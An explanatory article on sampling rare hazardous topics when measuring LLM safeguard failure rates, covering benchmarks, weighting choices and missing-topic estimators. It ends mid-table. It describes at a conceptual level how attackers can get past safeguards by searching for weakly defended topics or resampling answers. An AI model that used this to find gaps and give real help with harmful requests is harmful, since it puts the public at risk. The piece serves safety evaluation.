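# Sampling the long tail of hazardous topics when testing model safeguards

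## Why a test set can miss the topics where a safeguard fails

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Many developers also run separate classifiers, programs that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. A model's safeguard is its trained refusals, its classifiers, or both. To measure a safeguard, an evaluator sends the model a set of harmful prompts, grades the answers and reports the percentage that are refusal failures, meaning answers that gave real help with something the safeguard was meant to stop. The grader may be a person or another model.

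AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has an official set of 12,000 confidential prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crimes, privacy and indiscriminate weapons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). A group of language models labels each answer as violating or not, and the score is the percentage labelled violating. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a score under 0.1%, so a system can give up to eleven violating answers and still earn it. If a narrow subject had only eleven prompts in the set, a model could help with every one and still score 0.09% overall. The score for the subject's category would rise to 1.1%, which would show a problem somewhere among its 1,000 prompts but not identify the subject.

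A topic here is a hazardous subject defined much more narrowly than the categories of a usage policy. A topic is obscure if it makes up a very small share of requests or of existing test prompts, and the obscure topics together form the long tail. Test sets cover topics unevenly, and a safeguard that works on the familiar ones may fail on others that the set barely covers.

### The population behind the percentage

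A failure rate is the fraction of a set of requests on which a safeguard fails, but evaluators do not always specify the set. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and the second is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different result. For safeguards, the wider universe is the target population, meaning all the harmful requests about which the evaluator wants to make a claim, such as every harmful request that a model will receive in its first year of public use.

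*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets the same requirement for attack success rates, the percentages researchers publish when they try to break safeguards. Each rate estimates a probability over some distribution of harmful goals, but studies often go from a loose idea of safety to a dataset and a number without defining that distribution.

The simplest way to link a test set to its target population is to draw a simple random sample, in which every possible set of requests of the chosen size has the same chance of selection. Other designs can make some requests more likely to be selected than others and still support an estimate, provided the evaluator knows by how much. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* lists the conditions: units are selected at random, every unit has a positive probability of selection, and the statistician can calculate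 those probabilities. Without these conditions, according to slides from the US National Academies, statistical inference from the sample to the population is not valid.

By that standard, AILuminate supports a narrower claim than its size suggests. Its official set is a random sample from a pool of prompts, spread evenly over the hazards, that contracted suppliers wrote to a specification. Ghosh and colleagues did not use prompts recorded from real users, largely for privacy reasons. The sample therefore represents the pool, but random sampling does not show how well the pool represents actual requests.

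### An example programme of 2,000 prompts

Even a perfect random sample can miss an obscure topic. In an invented test, called the example programme, an evaluator draws a simple random sample of 2,000 prompts from the target population, collects one answer to each and makes no grading errors. The population has three strata, which are groups of requests that an evaluator could sample separately, though this one does not. A stratum's share is the fraction of the target population it contains.

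Group A covers the familiar topics and makes up 90% of requests, and the safeguard fails on 0.5% of them. Group B makes up 9% of requests, and the safeguard fails on 2% of them. Group C makes up the last 1%, split equally among 20 obscure topics. The safeguard fails on 5% of requests about 16 of these topics and 80% of requests about the other four.

| Part of the target population | Share | Failure rate | Expected prompts | Expected refusal failures |
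|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 0.5% | 1,800 | 9.0 |
| Group B | 9% | 2% | 180 | 3.6 |
| Group C, sixteen topics | 0.8% | 5% | 16 | 0.8 |
| Group C, four weak topics | 0.2% | 80% | 4 | 3.2 |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.83% | 2,000 | 16.6 |

Group C as a whole fails at 20%, the average over its topics. The overall rate is the sum of each share times its failure rate:

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.83%

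Each obscure topic has a share of 0.05%, so on average it receives one prompt out of 2,000. The chance that all 2,000 draws miss a given topic is (1 − 0.0005)^2000, or about 37%, so about seven of the 20 topics go untested in a typical run. A weak topic has about a 45% chance of showing no failures, either because no prompt covered it or because the safeguard happened to hold. All four weak topics show at least one failure in only about 9% of runs.

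An evaluator could hardly tell from the overall failure rate that the model gives real help with four out of five requests on four hazardous topics. If the safeguard failed on only 5% of requests on those topics, as it does on the other sixteen, the overall rate would be 0.68% instead of 0.83%, and the evaluator would expect 13.6 failures in a sample of 2,000 instead of 16.6. Chance alone moves the count by about four in either direction from one sample to the next, so 14 failures, or 0.7%, would be unremarkable in either case.

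The obscure topics account for 0.2% of the requests and about 19% of the refusal failures. Drawing a larger sample of the same kind is an inefficient way to find these failures. With 20,000 prompts, each obscure topic would get about ten, enough to reveal an 80% failure rate, but 16,200 of the 18,000 extra prompts would fall in group A.

### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare" can describe a topic, a failure or a single answer, and the remedy differs each time.

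A topic is rare if few requests concern it, regardless of how the model handles them. The weak topics in group C are rare in this sense, but the safeguard usually fails on them. The hard part for the evaluator is identifying such a topic and obtaining representative prompts on it. With five such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.2^5, about 3 in 10,000.

In group A, by contrast, requests are plentiful and failures are rare, at one in 200, so five prompts would show no failures more than 97% of the time. The evaluator needs hundreds of prompts to find a couple of failures, and naming the topics more carefully would not help much.

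The last kind appears when the evaluator sends one prompt many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt once may comply on a later attempt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful queries to five fairly small open-weight models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per query, built from its most probable words, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each query, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer, though this is not the share of all answers that were harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. When this probability is low, a model can look safe in a small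 trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

A test that takes one answer per prompt cannot distinguish the last two kinds. Group B's 2% failure rate could mean that one prompt in fifty always gets help, or that every prompt gets help one time in fifty. NIST found a similar ambiguity in ordinary capability tests. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, repeated answers to the same question were more consistent than on the fallacy problems, but performance varied more from one question to the next. The difference matters for a safeguard because a prompt that always fails helps only the people who happen to use it, while a small chance of failure on every prompt helps anyone who keeps asking.

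### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Much safety testing does not attempt random sampling. In red teaming, people or automated systems try to provoke bad behaviour and follow up whatever looks promising. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, who do this work at Microsoft, distinguish it from benchmarking in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) because benchmarks measure harms that are already defined. A red team can find a new category of harm, and its findings can be used in later benchmarks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming of this sort as an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism because it isn't meant to quantify anything.

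Search can find the weak topics of the example programme more easily than random sampling can. A specialist who suspected one of them would have an 80% chance of producing a failure with a single representative prompt, whereas the random sample might never include the topic. But one failure would not show how often the safeguard fails on that topic. If a red team reported one failure from each of the 20 obscure topics, the findings would look similar, even though four came from topics with an 80% failure rate and sixteen from topics with a 5% rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that after a prompt has produced a harmful response, the team may still not know how likely that prompt, or similar ones, are to do so again.

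A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one based on the last, has run only one trial. The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against a model that has the weakness, and how often it succeeds against one that is acceptably safe. Kaur recommends measuring the first rate on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and finds that almost no laboratory reports the result.

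Sampling supplies the denominator and an estimate of the likely error, but only for the population that the evaluator sampled. Kaur imagines a model whose failures all occur on inputs that the test almost never includes but users almost always send. Finding no failures in the test then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless the evaluator can justify an assumption that connects the test inputs to the ones users send. Group C is a milder case because the random sample can reach its topics, though too rarely for the evaluator to learn much about any one of them.

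Software engineers have debated the same choice. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared "debug testing", which probes a program for defects, with "operational testing", which feeds it inputs in the proportions expected in use. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability, but neither method was always better at improving the program. Debug testing may find more bugs, but if users would rarely encounter them, fixing them barely improves reliability. However, Frankl and colleagues judged a bug's importance only by how often it causes failures, and set aside how bad those failures are. This omission matters a great deal for hazardous topics, where one answer on a rarely requested subject could matter more than many on a common one.

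### The rare-population problem

Survey statisticians know the difficulty with group C as the problem of sampling rare populations, which are subsets that make up from a tenth to a thousandth or less of a larger population. In *Sampling Rare Populations*, Kalton and Anderson (1986) rank designing efficient samples of such populations among the most challenging tasks in their field. They distinguish three quantities a survey might estimate. The rare group's share of the larger population corresponds to a topic's share, and the average within the group corresponds to the failure rate on that topic. The product of the two is the group's contribution to the overall average, which for one weak topic is 0.05% × 80%, or 0.04 percentage points.

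The difficulty of sampling a rare group depends on the sampling frame, the list from which the statistician draws the sample. If an adequate list of the group exists, Kalton and Anderson see no special problem, since standard methods apply. If none exists, the usual method is screening, which means questioning a great many people to find the few who qualify. They cite a survey of disabled people that began with questionnaires to 250,000 households. An evaluator who tried to collect 50 prompts on one obscure topic by reading through a random stream of harmful requests would have to read about 100,000 of them. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) makes the same distinction: selection is fairly straightforward when the frame shows who belongs to the group, and a major challenge when nobody can identify the members in advance. An evaluator is close to the easy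 case when a topic is already on a list and prompts are labelled by topic, but faces the hard case when nobody has thought to list the topic.

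## Choosing which failure rate to estimate

An evaluator who knew the exact failure rate on every topic would still have to decide how to combine those rates. For the example programme, reasonable choices give results from 0.83% to 80%. The choice also determines how much an obscure topic counts, so the evaluator has to make it before drawing a sample.

### Five candidates

For each topic, let W be its share of the target population, p the failure rate on it, and s a severity weight for the harm one failure does. T is the number of topics, Σ denotes a sum over all topics, and the tolerance is the highest failure rate the evaluator would accept on any topic.

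The example programme needs a few more assumptions. Group A contains 30 topics and group B contains 50, which makes 100 with the 20 obscure ones. Topics in the same group have equal shares, and every topic in A or B has its group's failure rate. A failure on an obscure topic does ten times as much harm as a failure on any other topic.

| Quantity | Formula | Example programme |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-weighted rate | Σ(W × p) | 0.83% |
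| Severity-weighted rate | Σ(W × s × p) / Σ(W × s) | 2.4% |
| Equal-weight average over topics | Σp / T | 5.15% |
| Share of topics above a tolerance of 10% | number of topics with p > 10%, divided by T | 4% |
| Worst topic's rate | largest p | 80% |

The traffic-weighted rate is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets real help. Multiplying it by the number of harmful requests gives a forecast of incidents. A million requests, for example, would produce about 8,300 refusal failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this multiplication, and repeats it under narrower and broader definitions of failure because the forecast depends on what counts as one. But its failure rate gives 90 test prompts equal weight, so the forecast holds only if users send those prompts equally often. In the example programme, using the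 equal-weight average instead of the traffic-weighted rate would forecast 51,500 failures rather than 8,300.

OpenAI has estimated traffic-weighted rates on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Most predictions came within a factor of two to five of the rate later observed, although one was too low by a factor of 21. These rates are per conversation, including harmless ones, so they are much lower than rates per harmful request. Because a random sample of conversations can miss rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

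The equal-weight average gives a topic with 0.05% of requests as much influence as one with 3%. This makes failures on obscure topics visible, but the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the topics. Merging the 20 obscure topics into one would cut the average from 5.15% to 1.7% and the worst topic's rate from 80% to 20%, even though the model hadn't changed. The traffic-weighted rate would stay at 0.83%.

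Severity weights address a different complaint, that a count of failures treats a minor lapse and a catastrophic one alike. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of models on Chinese-language prompts, shows that accounting for severity can change which risks take priority. Of its seven risk categories, illegal activities had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers, at 18.27%, but the highest rate of highly actionable ones, at 13.28%. Defensible weights are hard to find, however, and the choice can greatly affect the result. In the example programme, counting a failure on an obscure topic as a hundred times as serious as one elsewhere, rather than ten times, would raise the severity-weighted rate from 2.4% to 10.4%. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity.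 Only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

The choice of failure rate can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model fails on 0.9% of requests in group A, 2% in group B and 5% on every obscure topic. Its traffic-weighted rate is 1.04%, higher than the first model's 0.83%, but its equal-weight average is 2.27%, less than half the first model's 5.15%. More data would not settle which model is safer, because both sets of figures are already exact.

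### When the attacker chooses the topic

Using any average in the table assumes that its weights are a useful guide to what people will ask. But a malicious user who is willing to pursue any of several harmful projects could try them all and go ahead with the one the model helps with. Strong safeguards on the other topics would not stop them. The textbook rule for this in computer security, the "principle of easiest penetration", is to expect an intruder to use any available way in.

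There is some evidence that safeguards leave such openings. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that their effectiveness varies hugely with the type of harmful request. Its most striking sign of progress came from biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, where the expert effort needed to get past safeguards rose roughly 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

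It takes little targeting to upset an average. If a fraction f of harmful requests came from people who had found the weak topics, and the rest followed the usual pattern, the overall failure rate would be:

(1 − f) × 0.83% + f × 80%

At f = 1%, the rate is 1.6%, about double the original.

The usual reply is that real attackers are less thorough than the textbook intruder. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that attacks cost money and that profitable targets are hard to recognise, especially when rare. If clues give an attacker a 90% chance of picking a good target when one in 100 is viable, the same clues give only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the same economics to explain why most internet users escape harm each year despite poor security. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that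 mass attackers would tend to exploit only one weakness per software version and be slow to adopt new ones, and data on two million attack signatures supported this.

This reply only partly applies to chatbots. A criminal who attacks thousands of strangers has to make a profit on average, but a person who wants help with one act of serious harm does not, and prompts are cheap. In the example programme, a user who had the list of 100 topics and tried them at random, one prompt at a time, would need about 31 prompts on average to get help on a weak one. The better protection is that most people seeking such help presumably have a particular aim, which the four weak topics may not serve, and do not have the list.

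*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) takes a middle position. It models novices with less than $30,000 to spend and assigns them a distribution of the time they would put into an attempt. An evaluator could treat the choice of topic similarly, by assuming that some users search for topics where the safeguards are weak but have limited patience.

Relying on the worst topic is also statistically flawed, because the highest observed rate tends to reflect bad luck as well as a bad safeguard. Suppose an evaluator sends 20 prompts on each of 100 topics and the true failure rate is 2% on all of them. The highest observed rate will almost certainly be at least 10%, and in about half of such tests it will be at least 15%. *SureMap* (2024), which concerns measuring a model's performance on many groups at once, notes that separate averages for each group are unbiased but can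 be poor estimates for groups with few samples. Taking the largest of these noisy averages biases the estimate upward. The highest observed rate can also be too low, since an untested topic may be worse than any in the results.

A maximum also depends on how many cases it covers. Angell and colleagues give the formula for single queries. If a random query has probability F of staying at or below some level of risk, the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. When one query in 1,000 exceeds the level, the worst of 100 queries has about a 10% chance of exceeding it, and the worst of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. Jones and colleagues used tests of at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

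The share of topics whose failure rate exceeds a tolerance is less affected by one unlucky result. In the test where every topic fails at 2%, the share observed above 10% would average 0.7%, close to its true value of zero. This measure still gives an obscure topic full weight, but it doesn't show how far each failing topic exceeds the tolerance. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies a similar measure to 100 harmful prompts, estimating how many the model refuses more than 95% of the time.

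### The prompts in the test and the prompts outside it

All five quantities describe requests that the evaluator has mostly never seen, so NIST's distinction between a fixed test set and the wider universe of similar questions applies to each. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe "generalized accuracy".

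Suppose a test set has five prompts on an obscure topic, and the model always helps with four and always refuses the fifth. The failure rate on those five prompts is exactly 80%, but 80% is a very uncertain estimate for the whole topic. If the five are a random sample of prompts on the topic, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. Collecting more answers to the same five prompts would not narrow the interval much, because the uncertainty comes from the prompts that the evaluator did not sample.

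In its own tests on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, was valid for the second measure and too wide for the first. (NIST's regression models can narrow the uncertainty further, at the price of more assumptions.)

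Claims about obscure topics require generalized accuracy, because a malicious user is unlikely to type one of the evaluator's five prompts. But generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the set, not topics the set leaves out.

### When two rates are comparable

Evaluators often want to know whether one safeguard is better than another, or whether a model does worse on one topic than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. It must make sense to compare the quantities that the rates are meant to measure, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Either condition can fail even when the confidence intervals are narrow.

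They define the underlying quantity by what counts as success, which harmful goals the test covers and in what proportions, the conditions of the attack, and the rule for combining several attempts. One study they examine reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts and an older one on 31%. The researchers generated 392 answers to each prompt with the new method and graded the most promising, but generated only one answer per prompt with the older method. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time, so the two figures could not show which method was more effective.

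Kaur describes a similar confusion in the published results for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers drew five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one harmful answer. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but readers cannot calculate the rate per answer because the document does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

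Even matching definitions are not enough if the measurements are poor. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and judged that only one clearly broke the relevant policy. They also show how a grader can create a false difference between models. In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, but it makes different kinds of error on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

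An evaluator can reasonably compare two versions of a model when both are tested on the same sample of prompts, with the same number of answers and the same definition of failure, and when the grader's errors are similar for both or have been corrected for. Comparing topics requires the same care, particularly if the grader is less knowledgeable about the obscure ones.

### Style, language and length of conversation

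A topic's failure rate is an average over the ways people might ask about it. Suppose a safeguard fails on 2% of English prompts about a topic and 30% of prompts in another language. If 90% of prompts in the target population are in English, the topic's failure rate is 4.8%. If half are, it is 16%. Two evaluators who assume different language mixes could therefore test the same model without error and disagree about whether the topic exceeds a tolerance of 10%.

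The definition of the target population therefore has to specify the mix of languages, styles and conversation lengths as well as the topics. A claim about plain, single-turn English prompts is acceptable if it is limited to those prompts. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed used isolated single-turn exchanges, which provide little evidence about requests that develop over a long conversation. If style varies between topics, the evaluator can also mistake a difference in wording for a difference in hazard.

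Williams and colleagues kept the earlier turns of real conversations, so they didn't have to invent a mix. They also listed what they left out, including business accounts and conversations with attached files, and limited their estimates to the remaining traffic. An evaluator without records of real conversations has to choose the proportions and publish them.

### Matching the quantity to the purpose

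| Purpose of the test | Quantity to estimate | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast how many refusal failures will occur in use | Traffic-weighted rate, times the volume of harmful requests | The period, products and kinds of prompt covered |
| Compare the expected harm from two models | Severity-weighted rate, times Σ(W × s) if their traffic differs | The severity scale, and the result under another plausible scale |
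| Check whether safety training extends to little-used topics | Equal-weight average over topics | The topic list and how finely it divides the subject |
| Check whether each topic meets a minimum standard | Share of topics above a tolerance | The tolerance and the number of prompts per topic |
| Assess exposure to a user who can search for a weak topic | Worst topic's rate, with an upper bound | The topics tested and the amount of searching assumed |
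| Detect changes between versions on a fixed test set | Failure rate on those prompts | A statement that the result covers only those prompts |

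## Listing hazardous topics and estimating how many are missing

An evaluator needs a list of topics to average failure rates across them or to count those whose failure rate exceeds a tolerance. This list is the sampling frame, so a topic missing from it cannot be selected, however large the test. Existing test sets are the easiest source for the list, but they cover hazards very unevenly.

### How uneven the existing sets are

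The best-known audit, *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4 to sort the prompts from ten earlier datasets of unsafe requests into 44 categories. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and computer intrusion were heavily overrepresented. Self-harm had roughly a third as many prompts as fraud, and few prompts covered privacy violations or crimes involving animals. The researchers then built a balanced set of 440 prompts, ten per category. After they removed duplicates and poor prompts, many categories had too few left, so they wrote more. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to earlier prompts.

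A test set can be balanced across categories and still cover the topics within a category unevenly. BeaverTails, a public dataset with 14 harm categories, has 148 test prompts under self-harm. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, relabelled them by specific behaviour, using keyword matching and manual review. Most of the prompts concerned a few behaviours, such as suicide, and emotional forms of self-harm were almost absent. A model's failure rate on those 148 prompts would therefore mostly reflect how it handles those few behaviours. The size of the gap depends on the list of behaviours used for relabelling, which the researchers drafted with GPT-4.

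More recent audits cover more datasets in less detail. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. Of these, 113 were only in English. About half were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contained natural conversations between users and models. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they examined, or 81%, tested only for predefined risks, using fixed triggers. Only two tested for unforeseen risks.

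Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find the categories. They pooled prompts from five datasets, including BeaverTails and AILuminate, converted each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, and grouped prompts with similar numbers. Six groups fitted best, and the datasets differed in emphasis, with one concentrating on privacy and another on self-harm. Some of the separation may reflect style, since typical prompts in two of the datasets were more than five times as long as those in the other three. A more important limit for obscure topics is that grouping prompts cannot reveal a subject that all five datasets omit, and six groups are too coarse to show a narrow one.

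*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that the omissions follow a pattern, so the topics on the list may not represent the missing ones. Teams in a few jurisdictions write the standard benchmarks in English, and the harms they miss are concentrated in other languages and in non-Western settings. A safeguard tuned with the same benchmarks may well be weaker in those languages and settings.

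### Test prompts and real requests

Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared wording, the average similarity was 0.18 among prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. By either measure, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to user queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other at least about as much as they differed from the user queries, so combining them does not bring an evaluator much closer to real use.

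Some of this gap is unavoidable, since most people ask chatbots for nothing harmful. Kaur says that the queries represent ordinary use and that the comparison does not measure how far the benchmarks are from real misuse. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks, which is what its designers want. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

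Public logs show that some kinds of harmful content can be in much greater demand than others. Yu and colleagues report that in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries, violence and extremism 0.79%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%. Sexual content was about 120 times as common as self-harm. An unweighted score from a benchmark with equal numbers of prompts on each topic would therefore predict incidents poorly.

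Using a log does not solve the problem of uneven coverage, however. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, took some of its harmful prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Those prompts were heavily concentrated in three of 14 hazard categories, all three related to hate or sexual material, so the researchers had to cap the number from each category. Logs reflect which topics are popular, so they may contain few prompts about the most dangerous ones.

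### Where topics come from

A usage policy is a natural starting point because it defines what the safeguard is supposed to stop. However, its categories are broad and cover only what its writers anticipated. Incident records, such as court cases or a company's own abuse investigations, add things that people have done, but a hazard enters them only after someone has acted on it and someone else has noticed.

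For obscure topics, the most productive source is probably the classifications that specialists already maintain, such as registers of hazardous substances, export-control lists and crime codes. Specialists try to make these exhaustive within a field, which AI benchmark developers rarely do. The entries need a lot of sorting, because many are irrelevant to a chatbot and others differ in ways that matter for customs checks but not for testing a safeguard.

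Usage logs show how often each topic comes up, but only among people who chose to ask that product. Interviews with experts can fill some of the gaps if the evaluator chooses them carefully. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They found that these practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Investigators, clinicians and safety inspectors may know of hazards that dataset builders have not encountered. The evaluator needs only the name and boundaries of each topic from them, not how to cause the harm.

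Lists from different sources use different names and levels of detail, so combining them means reconciling these differences. Xie and colleagues did this in two stages. They first merged the category lists of their ten datasets and split vague entries such as "illegal activities" into specific ones. GPT-4 then sorted the existing prompts into categories, and four of the researchers examined the prompts that fitted nowhere and decided whether to add a category or divide one. They repeated this stage until all four agreed that the list needed no more changes. The final list covers every prompt in the ten datasets, but the procedure could not find topics missing from all ten.

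### Combining incomplete lists

When no single list covers a population, survey statisticians use several incomplete lists together in a multiple-frame survey. If one list has 80 topics, a second has 60, and 40 topics are on both, the combined list has 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 topics.

Topics on both lists are more likely to be selected. If an evaluator independently draws a quarter of the topics from each list, a topic on only one list has a 25% chance of selection, but a topic on both has a chance of 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. Well-known topics tend to be on both lists, so an unweighted average would overrepresent them. The simplest remedy is to merge the lists and remove duplicates before sampling. If that is impractical, the evaluator can record which lists contain each selected topic and weight that topic by the inverse of its inclusion probability.

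The overlap can also be used to estimate roughly how many topics both lists miss. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what fraction of a second catch is already marked. In the example, 40 of the 60 topics on the second list, or two-thirds, are also on the first. If the lists are independent and every topic is equally easy to find, the first list contains about two-thirds of all topics. It has 80 topics, so the estimated total is 80 ÷ 2/3 = 120. The two lists together cover 100 of these, which leaves about 20 on neither list.

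Safety datasets are often not compiled independently. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. Copying inflates the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. If the second list's compilers had copied 20 of the shared topics from the first list, they would have found only 40 topics independently, 20 of them also on the first list. The estimated total would rise to 160, with 60 topics missing instead of 20.

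Evaluators can also extend a list by snowballing, in which each item leads to others. They might ask a specialist for neighbouring topics and the names of two colleagues to interview next. Röttger and colleagues started with 44 datasets they already knew, gained 51 from public suggestions, then snowballed from those 95, following references to find the last 49. Keyword searches worked badly for them, returning thousands of results while missing relevant datasets that never used the word "safety".

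Snowballing is a good way to find more topics, but it doesn't produce a representative list. Topics that many specialists mention are easy to find, while a topic known only to an isolated group may never come up. Because nobody can calculate a topic's chance of inclusion, the proportions in the list can't be used to estimate those among all hazardous topics. When a round of interviews produces nothing new, the evaluator may have reached everyone in one circle of acquaintances while other hazards remain unlisted. The evaluator can still draw a valid random sample from the finished list.

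### Estimating what a log leaves out

The rare topics in a random sample of harmful requests provide evidence about the topics missing from it. For example, a hypothetical log of 400 harmful requests, separate from the example programme, covers 120 topics. Of these, 48 appear once and 20 appear twice.

We first estimate how often the next request will concern a topic that is not in the log. Of the 400 logged requests, 48 have a topic that no other request shares. Any of these 48 would have introduced a new topic if it had arrived last, so about 12% of requests concern unseen topics. Statisticians call that fraction the missing mass, and this method of estimating it is called the Good-Turing estimate.

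The algebra confirms the intuition. Let W be a topic's share of harmful requests, n the number of requests in the log, and f₁ the number of topics seen exactly once. A topic appears exactly once with probability n × W × (1 − W)^(n−1). Adding this up over all topics gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives:

E[f₁] / n = Σ W × (1 − W)^(n−1)

The right-hand side is the probability that a new request concerns a topic absent from the previous n − 1 requests. For a log of 400 requests, the difference between n − 1 and n is negligible.

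The number of missing topics is harder to pin down, because 12% of requests could be spread over 50 unseen topics or 5,000. A minimum is available, however. Let f₀ be the number of unseen topics and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The expected counts are:

E[f₀] = Σ (1 − W)^n

E[f₁] = n × Σ W × (1 − W)^(n−1)

E[f₂] = (n(n − 1) / 2) × Σ W² × (1 − W)^(n−2)

Each term in the sum for f₁ is the product of (1 − W)^(n/2) and W × (1 − W)^(n/2−1). The squares of those two factors are the terms in the sums for f₀ and f₂. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products is never greater than the product of the two sums of squares. Applying it and rearranging gives the Chao1 lower bound:

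E[f₀] ≥ ((n − 1) / n) × E[f₁]² / (2 × E[f₂])

Substituting the log's observed counts for the expected ones gives (399/400) × 48² / (2 × 20) = 57.5, so at least 58 topics are missing. The list of 120 topics therefore covers at most about two-thirds of all the topics, even though it covers about 88% of the requests.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only when all topics are equally common. Real topics are not, so the true number of missing topics is usually higher than the Chao1 estimate. In the example programme, where the topics and their shares are known, a random log of 400 requests would miss about 41 of the 100 topics on average, including 16 of the 20 obscure ones. The Chao1 formula, applied to the average counts, gives only about 33. The unseen topics would account for 5.2% of requests, and the Good-Turing estimate would also average 5.2%.

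The missing mass limits how much the unseen topics can affect a traffic-weighted failure rate, but it does not limit the failure rate on the worst topic. Suppose the safeguard fails on 1% of requests about the 120 topics in the invented log. If it never failed on the unseen topics, the overall rate would be 0.88 × 1%, or 0.88%. If it always failed on them, the overall rate would be 12.88%. This range is wide, but reporting only the 1% would hide the uncertainty about the unseen topics.

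### Use in software testing and machine learning

Alan Turing devised the missing-mass estimate while breaking Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it. Ecologists have long used it and Chao1 to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both to software testing, where a program called a fuzzer runs another program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each path through the code is treated as a species. If the fuzzer has found no crash, any input that would cause one must follow an undiscovered path, so the missing mass gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the program.

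In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week. The reported figures make it possible to check the estimates against what the fuzzer later found:

| Time | Paths found | Estimated total | Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | about 6,370 | 7 in a million |
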